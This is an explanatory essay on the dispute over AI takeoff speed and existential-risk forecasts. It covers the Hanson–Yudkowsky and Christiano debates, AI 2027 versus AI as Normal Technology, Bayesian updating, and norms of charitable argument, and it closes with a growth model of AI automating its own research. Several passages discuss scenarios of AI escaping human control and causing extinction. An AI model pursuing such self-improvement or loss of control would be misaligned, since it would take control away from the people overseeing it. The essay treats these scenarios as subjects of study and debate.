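# Fair argument and rational disagreement about AI-risk forecasts that cannot yet be tested

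## What the dispute is about and why it is hard to test

An AI-risk forecast is a claim, often with a probability attached, about whether and when artificial intelligence will cause catastrophic harm. The worst harm discussed is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who have thought hard about AI give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI will quickly go far beyond human ability once it roughly matches it, and whether that would be catastrophic. They also disagree about whether anyone can know the answer beforehand.

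Researchers call the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff. A sharp takeoff happens too fast for society to correct its errors along the way, while a gradual one leaves time for repeated testing, correction and adjustment. The difference matters because people usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures. The French AI-safety centre CeSIA warns in its textbook that a fast takeoff might leave only one chance to get safety right. But a sharp takeoff need not be a disaster if the AI reliably does what its makers intend, and a gradual one can still end badly.

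### A short history

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "foom", slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly, in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), republished them as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve the set again, and keeps the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team worked on computer tools for building better computer tools, gave the first public demonstration of a mouse in 1968, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come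 from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on how fast a competitor's output feeds into its next round of improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

In the blogger Scott Alexander's retelling of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting, while Hanson expected it to take decades or longer. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now than it did then. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away and doubted that progress would come in lumps large enough to arrive without much warning.

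Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, restated the gradual case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and the two then debated it live in a chatroom (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). According to MIRI's summary (2021), Christiano held that the basic technology for general AI already existed and needed only steady scaling over the coming decades. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, and that when someone found out, the result would be a surprise and would very quickly become capable of saving or destroying the world. Christiano is a gradualist only relative to Yudkowsky, since he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

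Two widely read texts brought the argument to a larger public in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues against this whole genre of forecast. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of the essay, it treats AI as a technology akin to electricity, with a large impact, and not as something like a separate species. In slides of the same title, Arvind Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products that use it and from their slow spread through working life, and he sees a big gap between models and products. Later in 2025, Lifland, Larsen and a third co-author of *AI 2027* joined Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini in setting out what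 they agree on, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

### Two meanings of "sharp"

CeSIA notes that writers often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably. This obscures the difference between two forecasts. Some people expect AI's power over the world to jump from modest to overwhelming with almost nothing in between. Others expect it to pass through every intermediate level, but very quickly.

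Smooth growth can be slow or fast. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size follows the curve y = e^(mt), where t is time in years and m is the growth rate, and it doubles every (ln 2)/m years. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so m is roughly 0.03 a year. A four-year doubling needs an m of about 0.17, and a one-year doubling about 0.69. All three curves are smooth, so we can't infer from smoothness alone whether people would have time to notice a mistake and fix it.

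Yudkowsky expects a jump. In the 2021 transcript his main scenario has the economy growing at an ordinary 5% a year until, with no faster stage in between, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He grants that some underlying quantity will always turn out to have been continuous: an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical. What he denies is that continuity in the machinery brings continuity in the effects. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose IQ triples every year, on a scale that nobody can yet measure well. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, though the rate of improvement never changed. (Yudkowsky goes further, and expects the underlying progress to have gaps in it too.)

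Christiano forecasts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He would be wrong if output jumped, or if it climbed steeply enough to skip the four-year doubling.

*AI 2027* forecasts progress that is "continuous, but rapid", in the words of the joint statement, and that accelerates dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research. It measures the speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without. If the cost of training a model of given quality halves every year under human researchers, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, though only for some weeks, until diminishing returns and physical limits set in. Progress would still be continuous, but five or ten years of research would take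 roughly 18 to 36 days.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are less certain of the pace than their title suggests. In their scenario, AIs take one year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors think it plausible that this could happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. There might be time for a good deal of correction over five years, but almost none in ten weeks.

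*AI 2027* agrees with Christiano about the shape of the curve, but may be closer to Yudkowsky about how much time there is to react. Showing that technologies rarely jump therefore partly answers Yudkowsky but hardly weakens the forecast in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does apply to that forecast's steep climb. They think that strong general AI can come only from a feedback loop with the real world, and that this loop limits the pace.

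### Three meanings of "untestable"

Critics often call AI-risk forecasts untestable. The word can mean that no observation could ever count for or against the claim, that evidence exists but none of it will be decisive before the event, or that the claim is worded too vaguely to score.

Few claims in this dispute are closed to all evidence. A forecast without a date comes close, since no number of years without a catastrophe can refute "AI will one day destroy us". So does a whole worldview, meaning the assumptions and standards of evidence a person uses to interpret facts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own worldview as almost tautological, and remark that contradictory worldviews can each look that way to the people who hold them. But the joint statement quotes them as saying that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive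 self-improvement is achieved, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reports, at second hand, that Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

There can be evidence for or against the central claim about sharp takeoff, but there is no decisive test before the event. Astral Codex Ten explains that Christiano expects steady growth, Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, and these worlds "look the same until you are dead". This slightly overstates the difficulty. In another 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky called one news item an "iota of evidence" for his opponent, and two weeks later he said that a new game-playing system, EfficientZero, would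 falsify Christiano's view of frontier AI if the claims made for it were true. A four-year doubling of world output with everyone still alive at the end would also be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. But such an observation might come very late, and the earlier ones are weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues report that members of the two 2025 camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and failed to find any.

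Vague wording is the only defect in these forecasts that the parties can fix by themselves. In 2021 Christiano predicted that things would get "crazy" before superintelligence, and Yudkowsky could not tell what that ruled out. When pressed, Christiano spoke of Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and then of trillions invested across the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, which gave them a concrete disagreement. Yudkowsky's own early forecast had the same weakness. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he declined to predict the trajectory in numbers and held only that self-improving AI would either peter out or explode. A commenter named Phil objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot say that the explosion might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how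 small a target is without knowing where the projectile will go, and that a takeoff at human speed is a very small target. That is a fair reply about probability, but it provides no date or duration to check.

Extinction forecasts have another problem, which more careful wording can't fix. If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2040, survivors can mark the prediction wrong, but nobody would be left to mark it correct. The record of scored extinction forecasts can therefore contain only failures, however sound the forecasts were, so a long run of failures is weak evidence that the forecasters reasoned badly. (An existential catastrophe that left people alive, such as a permanent loss of control over the future, could be scored.) This asymmetry is not evidence for the forecasts, so any case for their numbers has to rest on something else.

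### How weak evidence should move a belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

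Suppose Ana's credence in a sharp takeoff is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and Ben's is 20%, or 1 to 4. AI then doubles the speed of AI research, and two years pass without upheaval. Both think this outcome is half as likely if a sharp takeoff is coming as if one is not, so the likelihood ratio is ½. Ana's odds fall to 2 to 1, a credence of 67%, and Ben's to 1 to 8, or 11%. Ana's odds are still sixteen times Ben's. Their credences would become close only after many such observations. After ten independent ones, both would be below half a percent. An observation that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes neither credence, however striking it looks.

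Real disputants often disagree about the ratio as well. When Astral Codex Ten discussed the language model GPT-3, the commenter Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a system predicts text. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that no one had been able to tell from that measure at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful. Looking at the same model, gradualists thought the important observation was the smooth trend, while Yudkowsky thought it was the unforeseen abilities.

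### Inside view and outside view

Bayes' rule does not supply the prior odds, and the two sides have disagreed about them for even longer. An inside-view forecast uses a causal model of the particular case, while an outside-view forecast uses the record of similar past cases. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from October 2005, Hanson took this distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken.

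Yudkowsky (2005) answered in the same thread that no past situation resembles the arrival of AI closely enough to support an outside view. He argued that an outside view needs data that come close to repeated draws from one source, like rolls of the same die. He said analogies do not qualify, and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the result should be. Hanson replied that inside views go wrong so often that even a rough outside view usually does much better, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition even though the world is not linear.

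Yudkowsky's complaint about analogies has some merit. He called it "reference class tennis" in a later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One blogger had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero. Hanson classed AI with changes in the pace of growth, of which he counted perhaps four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He wrote that those faster modes appeared "with little warning", so an outside view does not automatically favour a gradual takeoff. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson agreed that the inside and outside views form a continuum. He wrote that every forecaster uses abstractions, some drawn from surface features known to be useful and some from a theory of the inner workings, and that the key issue is how well grounded they are.

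## How to read an opposing argument fairly

Readers have to understand a forecast before they can judge how well grounded it is, and people in the AI dispute often complain that their opponents misunderstand them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that Scott Alexander's 2025 response to them "mostly talks past us". Philosophers and bloggers have proposed several rules for avoiding such misunderstandings. Some help a critic find out what an opponent believes, and others help find out whether the belief is true. A rule that works well for one purpose can do harm when used for the other.

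### The principle of charity

The principle of charity comes from the philosophy of language. W. V. Quine advised translators of an unknown language to suspect their translation before concluding that the speakers believe something plainly absurd. Donald Davidson went further and argued that understanding anyone requires charity. The philosopher Katharina Stevens explains the problem he wanted to solve in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025). An interpreter can't tell what a stranger means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her words mean. Davidson's solution is to assume that she is mostly right about her surroundings. If she says the same word whenever it starts to rain, the interpreter supposes that she has noticed the rain and is talking about it.

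In an argument, charity means reading an unclear passage in its more reasonable sense where the words allow it, even against one's first impression. Davidson's justification for charity does not cover this use. An interpreter can safely assume that a stranger is right about the rain, but two people arguing about AI takeoff can't assume that either of them is right about it. They also have to evaluate what they read, which requires some skepticism.

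So charity in argument needs its own justification. Stevens points out that a critic who attacks a clumsy version of an argument may soon have to start again on a repaired one. A badly worded argument can still contain good reasons, and people readily pick the weaker reading of an argument when they already reject its conclusion. Stevens also makes a moral case, building on work by Trudy Govier. Anyone who argues at least pretends to be exchanging reasons in good faith. A critic who makes no effort to find the other person's reasons accepts that person's effort without returning it.

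Readers typically go wrong by improving an argument until its author no longer recognises it. Stevens cites Yitzhak Melamed's complaint about interpreters who refuse to believe that a great philosopher held a crazy view, and so lose whatever they could have learned from it. Similarly, a reader who admires Yudkowsky but can't take seriously a world in which everyone dies within seconds could easily decide that he only means that AI progress could be fast, which many people believe but isn't his view.

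Charity to one side can also be unfair to the other. Once a reader interprets an argument generously, any objection to it starts to look like a misunderstanding. Marcin Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity, and Stevens draws on Claire Lockard's work to explain how people exploit it. By calling an objection uncharitable, someone can avoid showing why it fails. The objector then has to find a version of the argument that survives the objection, and looks unintelligent or mean if they can't.

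### When charity does harm

Stevens traces these failures to an ambiguity about whose standards make an argument strong. A reader who practises what she calls egocentric charity looks for the version that seems strongest to the reader. A reader who practises emic charity tries to see why the argument seems strong to the person who made it. (Anthropologists use "emic" for a description of a custom as its own members see it.)

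Suppose an economist reads that AI will soon take over AI research and that progress will then explode. With egocentric charity, she may reinterpret this as a claim about the falling cost of research labour, which makes sense to her but leaves out the idea that a much more capable mind might find methods no human researcher would. With emic charity, she learns to explain exactly why the conclusion follows for those who believe it. She may then treat it only as a fact about AI researchers, without asking whether they are right.

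Stevens thinks the second mistake is as harmful as the first, and borrows an example to explain why. A man in the desert has angered a poisonous snake and believes that running will save him, so given his beliefs he has a reason to run. But this snake attacks whatever moves, so he ought to stand still. A reader who uses only emic charity can explain why the man runs, but never asks whether he is right about the snake.

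She recommends doing both in turn, which she calls complex charity. The reader first works out why the argument persuades its author and looks for beliefs the two share. The reader then uses those beliefs to look for a version they could also find persuasive. A reader who understands the original will notice if the new version departs from it. If the argument would be convincing only with such a departure, the reader has found a genuine objection.

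Stevens admits that this can still go wrong. Some recruiters for the radical right try to immerse people in a worldview until it replaces their own, and she thinks many listeners would be wise to refuse. Where two people share no ground at all, the first step is impossible, though she believes such cases are rare. The AI dispute does not seem to be one of them, since members of the *AI 2027* team wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Stevens argues from definitions and examples, and does not offer an experiment showing that people who follow her method understand each other better.

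### Repairing an argument or describing it

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of a position, even one its holder did not give. The name is a reversal of "straw man". The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed, is an exercise in description. To pass it, a critic has to state an opposing view so well that its holders accept the statement as their own. (In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's.)

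The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a longer procedure, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Steele's *Use Rapoport's Rules for Better Conversations and Disagreements* quotes the steps. The critic first restates the opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything learned from the opponent. The critic may offer a rebuttal only after completing these steps. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Dennett argues that the thrill of hunting for hidden contradictions encourages uharitable reading, which gives the critic an easy target that is usually irrelevant to the real issue.

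The first rule takes a lot of work to follow. *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* (Muehlhauser, 2016) observes that critics almost never follow it and that doing so is sometimes not worth the effort, although summaries of this quality save newcomers to a debate a great deal of time. The rule also mixes describing an argument with improving it. People may thank a critic for a better argument than the one they had, so their thanks don't prove that the summary was accurate.

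Rob Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, wants most arguments to consist of learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs), and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. He objects to "charity" because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others, and the accurate reading of an opponent is sometimes the less flattering one. He argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that a reader who tries to divide credit fairly between the two sides may get it wrong.

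Bensinger thinks steelmanning is useful for coming up with new ideas but gets in the way of understanding when it is a habit in conversation. He quotes two people who disliked having their own arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that the steelmanned versions rarely resembled his views. Yudkowsky wrote that the supposed improvement is usually weaker than the original. He did allow critics to offer their own version to reveal their assumptions, as long as they accept having it rejected.

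A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* defends the word "charity" as the name of a virtue, like honesty. On this view, steelmanning and passing the test are particular acts, like telling the truth on some occasion. The commenter has taught undergraduates to be charitable, but can hardly recall choosing between the two acts during a conversation.

Replying to Bensinger in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis (2024) argues that Bensinger has things backwards. Davis usually wants to know about the world, and cares much less about other people's models of it. He could not pass an Ideological Turing Test (ITT) for believers in Islam or in extrasensory perception, and this doesn't trouble him, because he has strong reasons for doubt and limited time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his own views before they point out a mistake,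 since that would make it harder for them to tell him. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a weakness in his ideas, he would rather repair it and learn something. He quotes a 2008 maxim by Steven Kaas: "if you're interested in producing truth, you will fix your opponents' arguments for them." Programmers make similar repairs whenever they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

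Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they are improving it, and that the right remedy is then to ask them to restate the original. A commenter on Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman ideas they didn't understand.

Davis is right that repairing an argument helps readers answer the question it addresses, whereas passing the test helps them understand the person who made it. Anyone who wants to know whether a takeoff will be sharp should look at the best argument for it, even if nobody has made that argument yet. Passing Yudkowsky's test would show only that they had understood Yudkowsky, who could still be mistaken.

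But his comparison with programming makes repairing an argument look safer than it is. A bad change to a program often shows up when someone runs it. Nobody can check an argument that way if it is about an event that can't be tested beforehand, so its author may be the only person who notices that a repair has broken it. Steelmanning is therefore much safer in a live conversation, where the author can reject the new version, than in a published essay.

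A person's actual reasons can also matter to the question. Suppose a well-informed researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and a reader replaces her reasons with some that he finds more sensible. If the substitutes fail, he may conclude that her estimate is unfounded without having examined her reasons for it.

Taking people exactly at their word does not solve the problem either, because the same statement can convey different things in different settings. According to *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, people in some settings consider a claim apart from its implications, while in others they expect the speaker to address them and treat silence as evasion. In a philosophy seminar, "extinction would be worse than a war" ranks two outcomes, but in a policy debate many people will hear it as support for starting a war to prevent extinction. The speaker may oppose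 such a war, believing that nobody should start wars or that it is wrong to act alone on a belief most people reject.

Commenters on that post discussed a real case, an article in which Yudkowsky accepted "some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop dangerous AI development. One commenter took him to think global nuclear war acceptable if it slowed AI down. Another pointed out that his words, read strictly, mention only a risk of unspecified size. A third thought he could have avoided such misreadings with clearer phrasing.

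### Arguing from motive

Some critics ignore an argument and talk about why a person makes it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe many such charges in a quarrel between two loose groups of researchers, one working mainly on the harms that AI already does and the other on the danger of losing control of it. Bristow and colleagues regard the usual picture of two camps as a caricature. Critics of the second group have called its concerns pseudo-religious, traced them to a corrupt ideology, or accused the group of serving AI companies. Others have dismissed work on present harms as arguments about status or as "pet issues".

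The charge about companies has some substance. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction makes a company's products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It can also help executives dominate discussions of regulation and draw attention away from copyright or surveillance. Some critics want people who work on extinction risk to acknowledge this benefit, whether or not the risk is real. That request is reasonable, and agreeing to it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

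Motive is relevant when someone asks others to take their word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased AI model is dangerous, and an independent tester then warns that it is. The tester would give this warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the reader's estimate rises to 50%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from an executive who profits when people think the model is dangerous. He would give it 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, so the ratio is only 1.125 and the estimate rises to about 22%.

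The executive's motive takes away most of the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the model any safer. A reader who hears the warning, learns of the motive and ends up below their original estimate of 20% has wrongly treated the warning as evidence of safety.

A warning deserves more weight when giving it goes against the speaker's interests. In the 2023 comments on *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, one commenter argued that companies were unlikely to call their own product deadly and propose a six-month halt just for marketing. Another asked which companies had said this on the record, and the first conceded that none had explicitly. The principle was sound, but the commenter had no explicit company statement to apply it to.

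An accusation that a group is a cult can contain a relevant point about how much weight its members' agreement deserves. If five hundred people hold a view because they all learned it from the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five hundred separate judgments would be. The same is true of agreement within a close-knit group of sceptics.

None of this answers an argument whose steps a reader can check. If someone argues from stated premises that automated research would speed up AI progress, the premises are true or false and the conclusion follows or doesn't, whoever is paying them. Motives are also easy to find on every side, since companies that want to avoid regulation gain when people dismiss the danger. Bristow and colleagues add that valuable and objectionable ideas often come knotted together, and that a field with bad origins can develop well. They want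 critics to identify which particular claims depend on the objectionable ideas. (The charge that sharp-takeoff forecasts are "theology" is partly a complaint about method, and to that extent it needs an answer about method.)

Stevens agrees with Govier that charity is a mistake towards people who clearly intend to deceive. Proof of deception is a good reason to stop relying on someone's word, or to stop talking to them, but if they also gave an argument that anyone can check, somebody still has to check it.

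### A worked case: can AI out-forecast people?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They said this applies particularly to teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

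The prediction concluded a longer argument that began with the claim that biology does not limit human ability. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because of their knowledge and tools, including AI. Machines beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, but that kind of speed is irrelevant in most real tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many of these tasks, most of the remaining error is due to chance and people are already close to the limit. They also admitted that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

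The Brier score helps make the claim precise. It is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p given the information available, a forecaster who gives it probability q can expect this score:

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which even the best possible forecaster would have, and the second is the forecaster's own error. When p is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor think, in effect, the second term is already close to zero for trained teams.

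Their prediction can be read in at least five ways.

| Reading | What the claim becomes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Evolution made people as good at forecasting as anything could ever be. | Any improvement in human forecasting over the past few decades |
| Literal | No AI, at any date, will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, whether they work alone or in teams. | An AI that clearly beats trained forecasters working alone |
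| Charitable | AI will not beat trained teams with simple tools, except perhaps by the small margin that better calibration would bring. | An AI that beats such teams by a wide margin |
| Steelmanned | Where the useful information is public and the outcome depends on decisions nobody has yet made, even a far more capable AI would gain too little accuracy to have power over people. | Evidence that a small edge in accuracy can bring a large gain in power |
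| One the authors would sign | Forecasting is not like chess. With the data of the day, trained teams using fairly simple tools can get almost all the accuracy there is to get, and the limit moves as data and training improve. | An AI that beats the trained teams of its day by a wide margin with the same data |

The last reading paraphrases Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement in their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*. The steelmanned reading is invented. It is easier to defend than the original because it covers fewer events and allows AI some advantage, but these changes would mislead anyone who wanted to know what Narayanan and Kapoor think.

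Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He accepts that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. He doubts that there is a single human level, since the most skilled person in a village of a hundred will lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better tools and methods raise the best human performance further. He grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may be little room for improvement in it.

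Alexander then turns to the history of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it seriously around 1985 and later identified superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's estimates. Alexander suggests that someone looking for the upper limit of forecasting skill would have named professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. He adds only at the end that life on the African savanna put no particular pressure on people to get the best possible Brier score.

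Narayanan and Kapoor quoted that final paragraph and wrote that Alexander's response focuses on biological limits. They had rejected the biological picture in a separate section. They asked whether he thought they were suggesting that a savanna-dweller who travelled to the present could predict elections. They acknowledged that he emphasises that human performance is not fixed, but said he treats this as a refutation of their thesis when it is central to it.

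Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint has some merit. Alexander quoted the opening of their section on human ability but left out the passage about how people have become more powerful through tools, with almost no change in biology. A reader who knows that passage will see that the savanna is irrelevant. But their summary of Alexander is also unfair. Most of his argument is about exceptional people and improving methods, and someone who knew it only from their reply would miss his best point.

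That point still holds after the correction. Better polling makes elections more predictable and so lowers the first term of the formula, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by saying that the limit moves. Identifying superforecasters and combining estimates more cleverly mainly lower the second term, because they get more out of the same information. If people kept finding such improvements after each apparent peak, it is fair to ask why today's best teams should have almost none left to find. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that forecasting has a fairly simple computational structure, so heavy computation adds little. The two sides disagree mainly about this claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor assert more than they argue for.

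What counts as human performance is also somewhat unclear. The essay compares AI with people who have "simple automated tools". In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools that people master, and say that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison. But if people may consult the AI they are competing against, they can always match it by copying its answer, and the prediction could never fail. The essay's version is therefore the fairer one to test. Whether the prediction has come true is a separate question from whether Alexander read it correctly.

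Unclear writing caused some of the misunderstanding between them. Alexander regards recursive self-improvement as the key disagreement, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treated it as a minor issue. They explained afterwards that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They conceded that the essay could have been much more explicit about this. They also declined to answer him point by point, because they expected to talk past him in turn. They said they would rather hold moderated conversations, where it is easier to ask the other side what it means.

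## The case for expecting a sharp takeoff

Most arguments for a sharp takeoff depend on recursive self-improvement. Nobody has yet seen AI systems do all of AI research, so people who expect such automation to cause a sudden acceleration can't point to an earlier case. They argue from what determines the speed of research and how that would change if AI did the work.

### Forecasting something new

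In a 2008 post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained when he thinks such an argument can work. If engineers know precisely how every part of a system behaves, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket. He called this the strong inside view. If a project resembles many earlier ones, he recommends the outside view. He thinks neither method works when something new changes the underlying causes, because nobody knows the parts well enough to calculate the outcome and there is no neutral way to settle which past cases are similar. He then recommends the weak inside view, in which the forecaster works out how the causes operate and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the reasons strongly favor one side.

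Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every year and a half. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. He did object when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the arrival of superintelligence, because the trend depends partly on how quickly human engineers think. An engineer who thought a million times faster would get through a year and a half of thinking in 47 seconds. Transistor counts would not double every 47 seconds, Astral Codex Ten notes, because other inputs would limit the pace. Yudkowsky concludes only that progress would be faster than before.

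Yudkowsky's later exchange with Christiano supports his view of past cases. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI to nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, a program that played Go far better than any before it. Christiano preferred ships, computers, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution. Deciding which of these AI resembles requires an idea of what drives progress in AI, and the two men disagree about that.

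The weak inside view has a problem too, because the forecaster decides whether the reasons are lopsided. Yudkowsky wondered how well this view had done in the past when it conflicted with a simple trend, but he could not think of a historical case. Hanson did not fully trust his own method either, and put the chance that his series of growth modes would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

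Even if Yudkowsky is right, "faster" may not mean too fast to correct. A sharp takeoff also requires either a jump in ability or a feedback loop that keeps speeding up.

### A jump in ability

Yudkowsky's main evidence that abilities can jump comes from human evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each multiplied the number of neurons by about four. The first made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. Perhaps most increases in the size of AI systems will bring modest improvements, and then one will bring a general ability that earlier systems lacked.

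Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for things other than technological ability, so a few simple changes may have been enough to make them much better at technology. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with excellent products and no sales department, whose sales soar when it finally hires one. AI companies are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such easy gains early, leaving no large ones for later.

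Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but pointed out that evolution selected humans for making handaxes and outwitting each other, not for building nuclear plants. The resulting brains happened to be general enough for nuclear physics. Developers who train AI on many tasks might reach that kind of generality just as unexpectedly. This is a good reason to think a jump is possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely one is when thousands of people are looking for every gain along the way. Yudkowsky also distrusts analogies of this kind when others use them.

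### How the feedback works

The feedback argument relies on AI improving itself, not on a sudden jump in capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The AI researchers would then improve the software they run on, making them more numerous and more capable.

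A simple model shows when this process speeds up and when it dies away. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let R be all the research effort that anyone has put into improving it so far. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that R grows at a rate equal to S:

dR/dt = S  and  S = R^r

The number r measures how well research pays. Each time cumulative effort doubles, software doubles r times.

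Doubling S requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling requires R to grow by the same factor from a larger base, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last, but research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.79 times as long. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into about 4.85 times the length of the first. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first takes three months, all ten take about 13 months when r is 1.5 and more than 13 years when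 r is 0.7.

No real quantity becomes infinite, of course. The infinite result only means that something outside the model has to stop the process.

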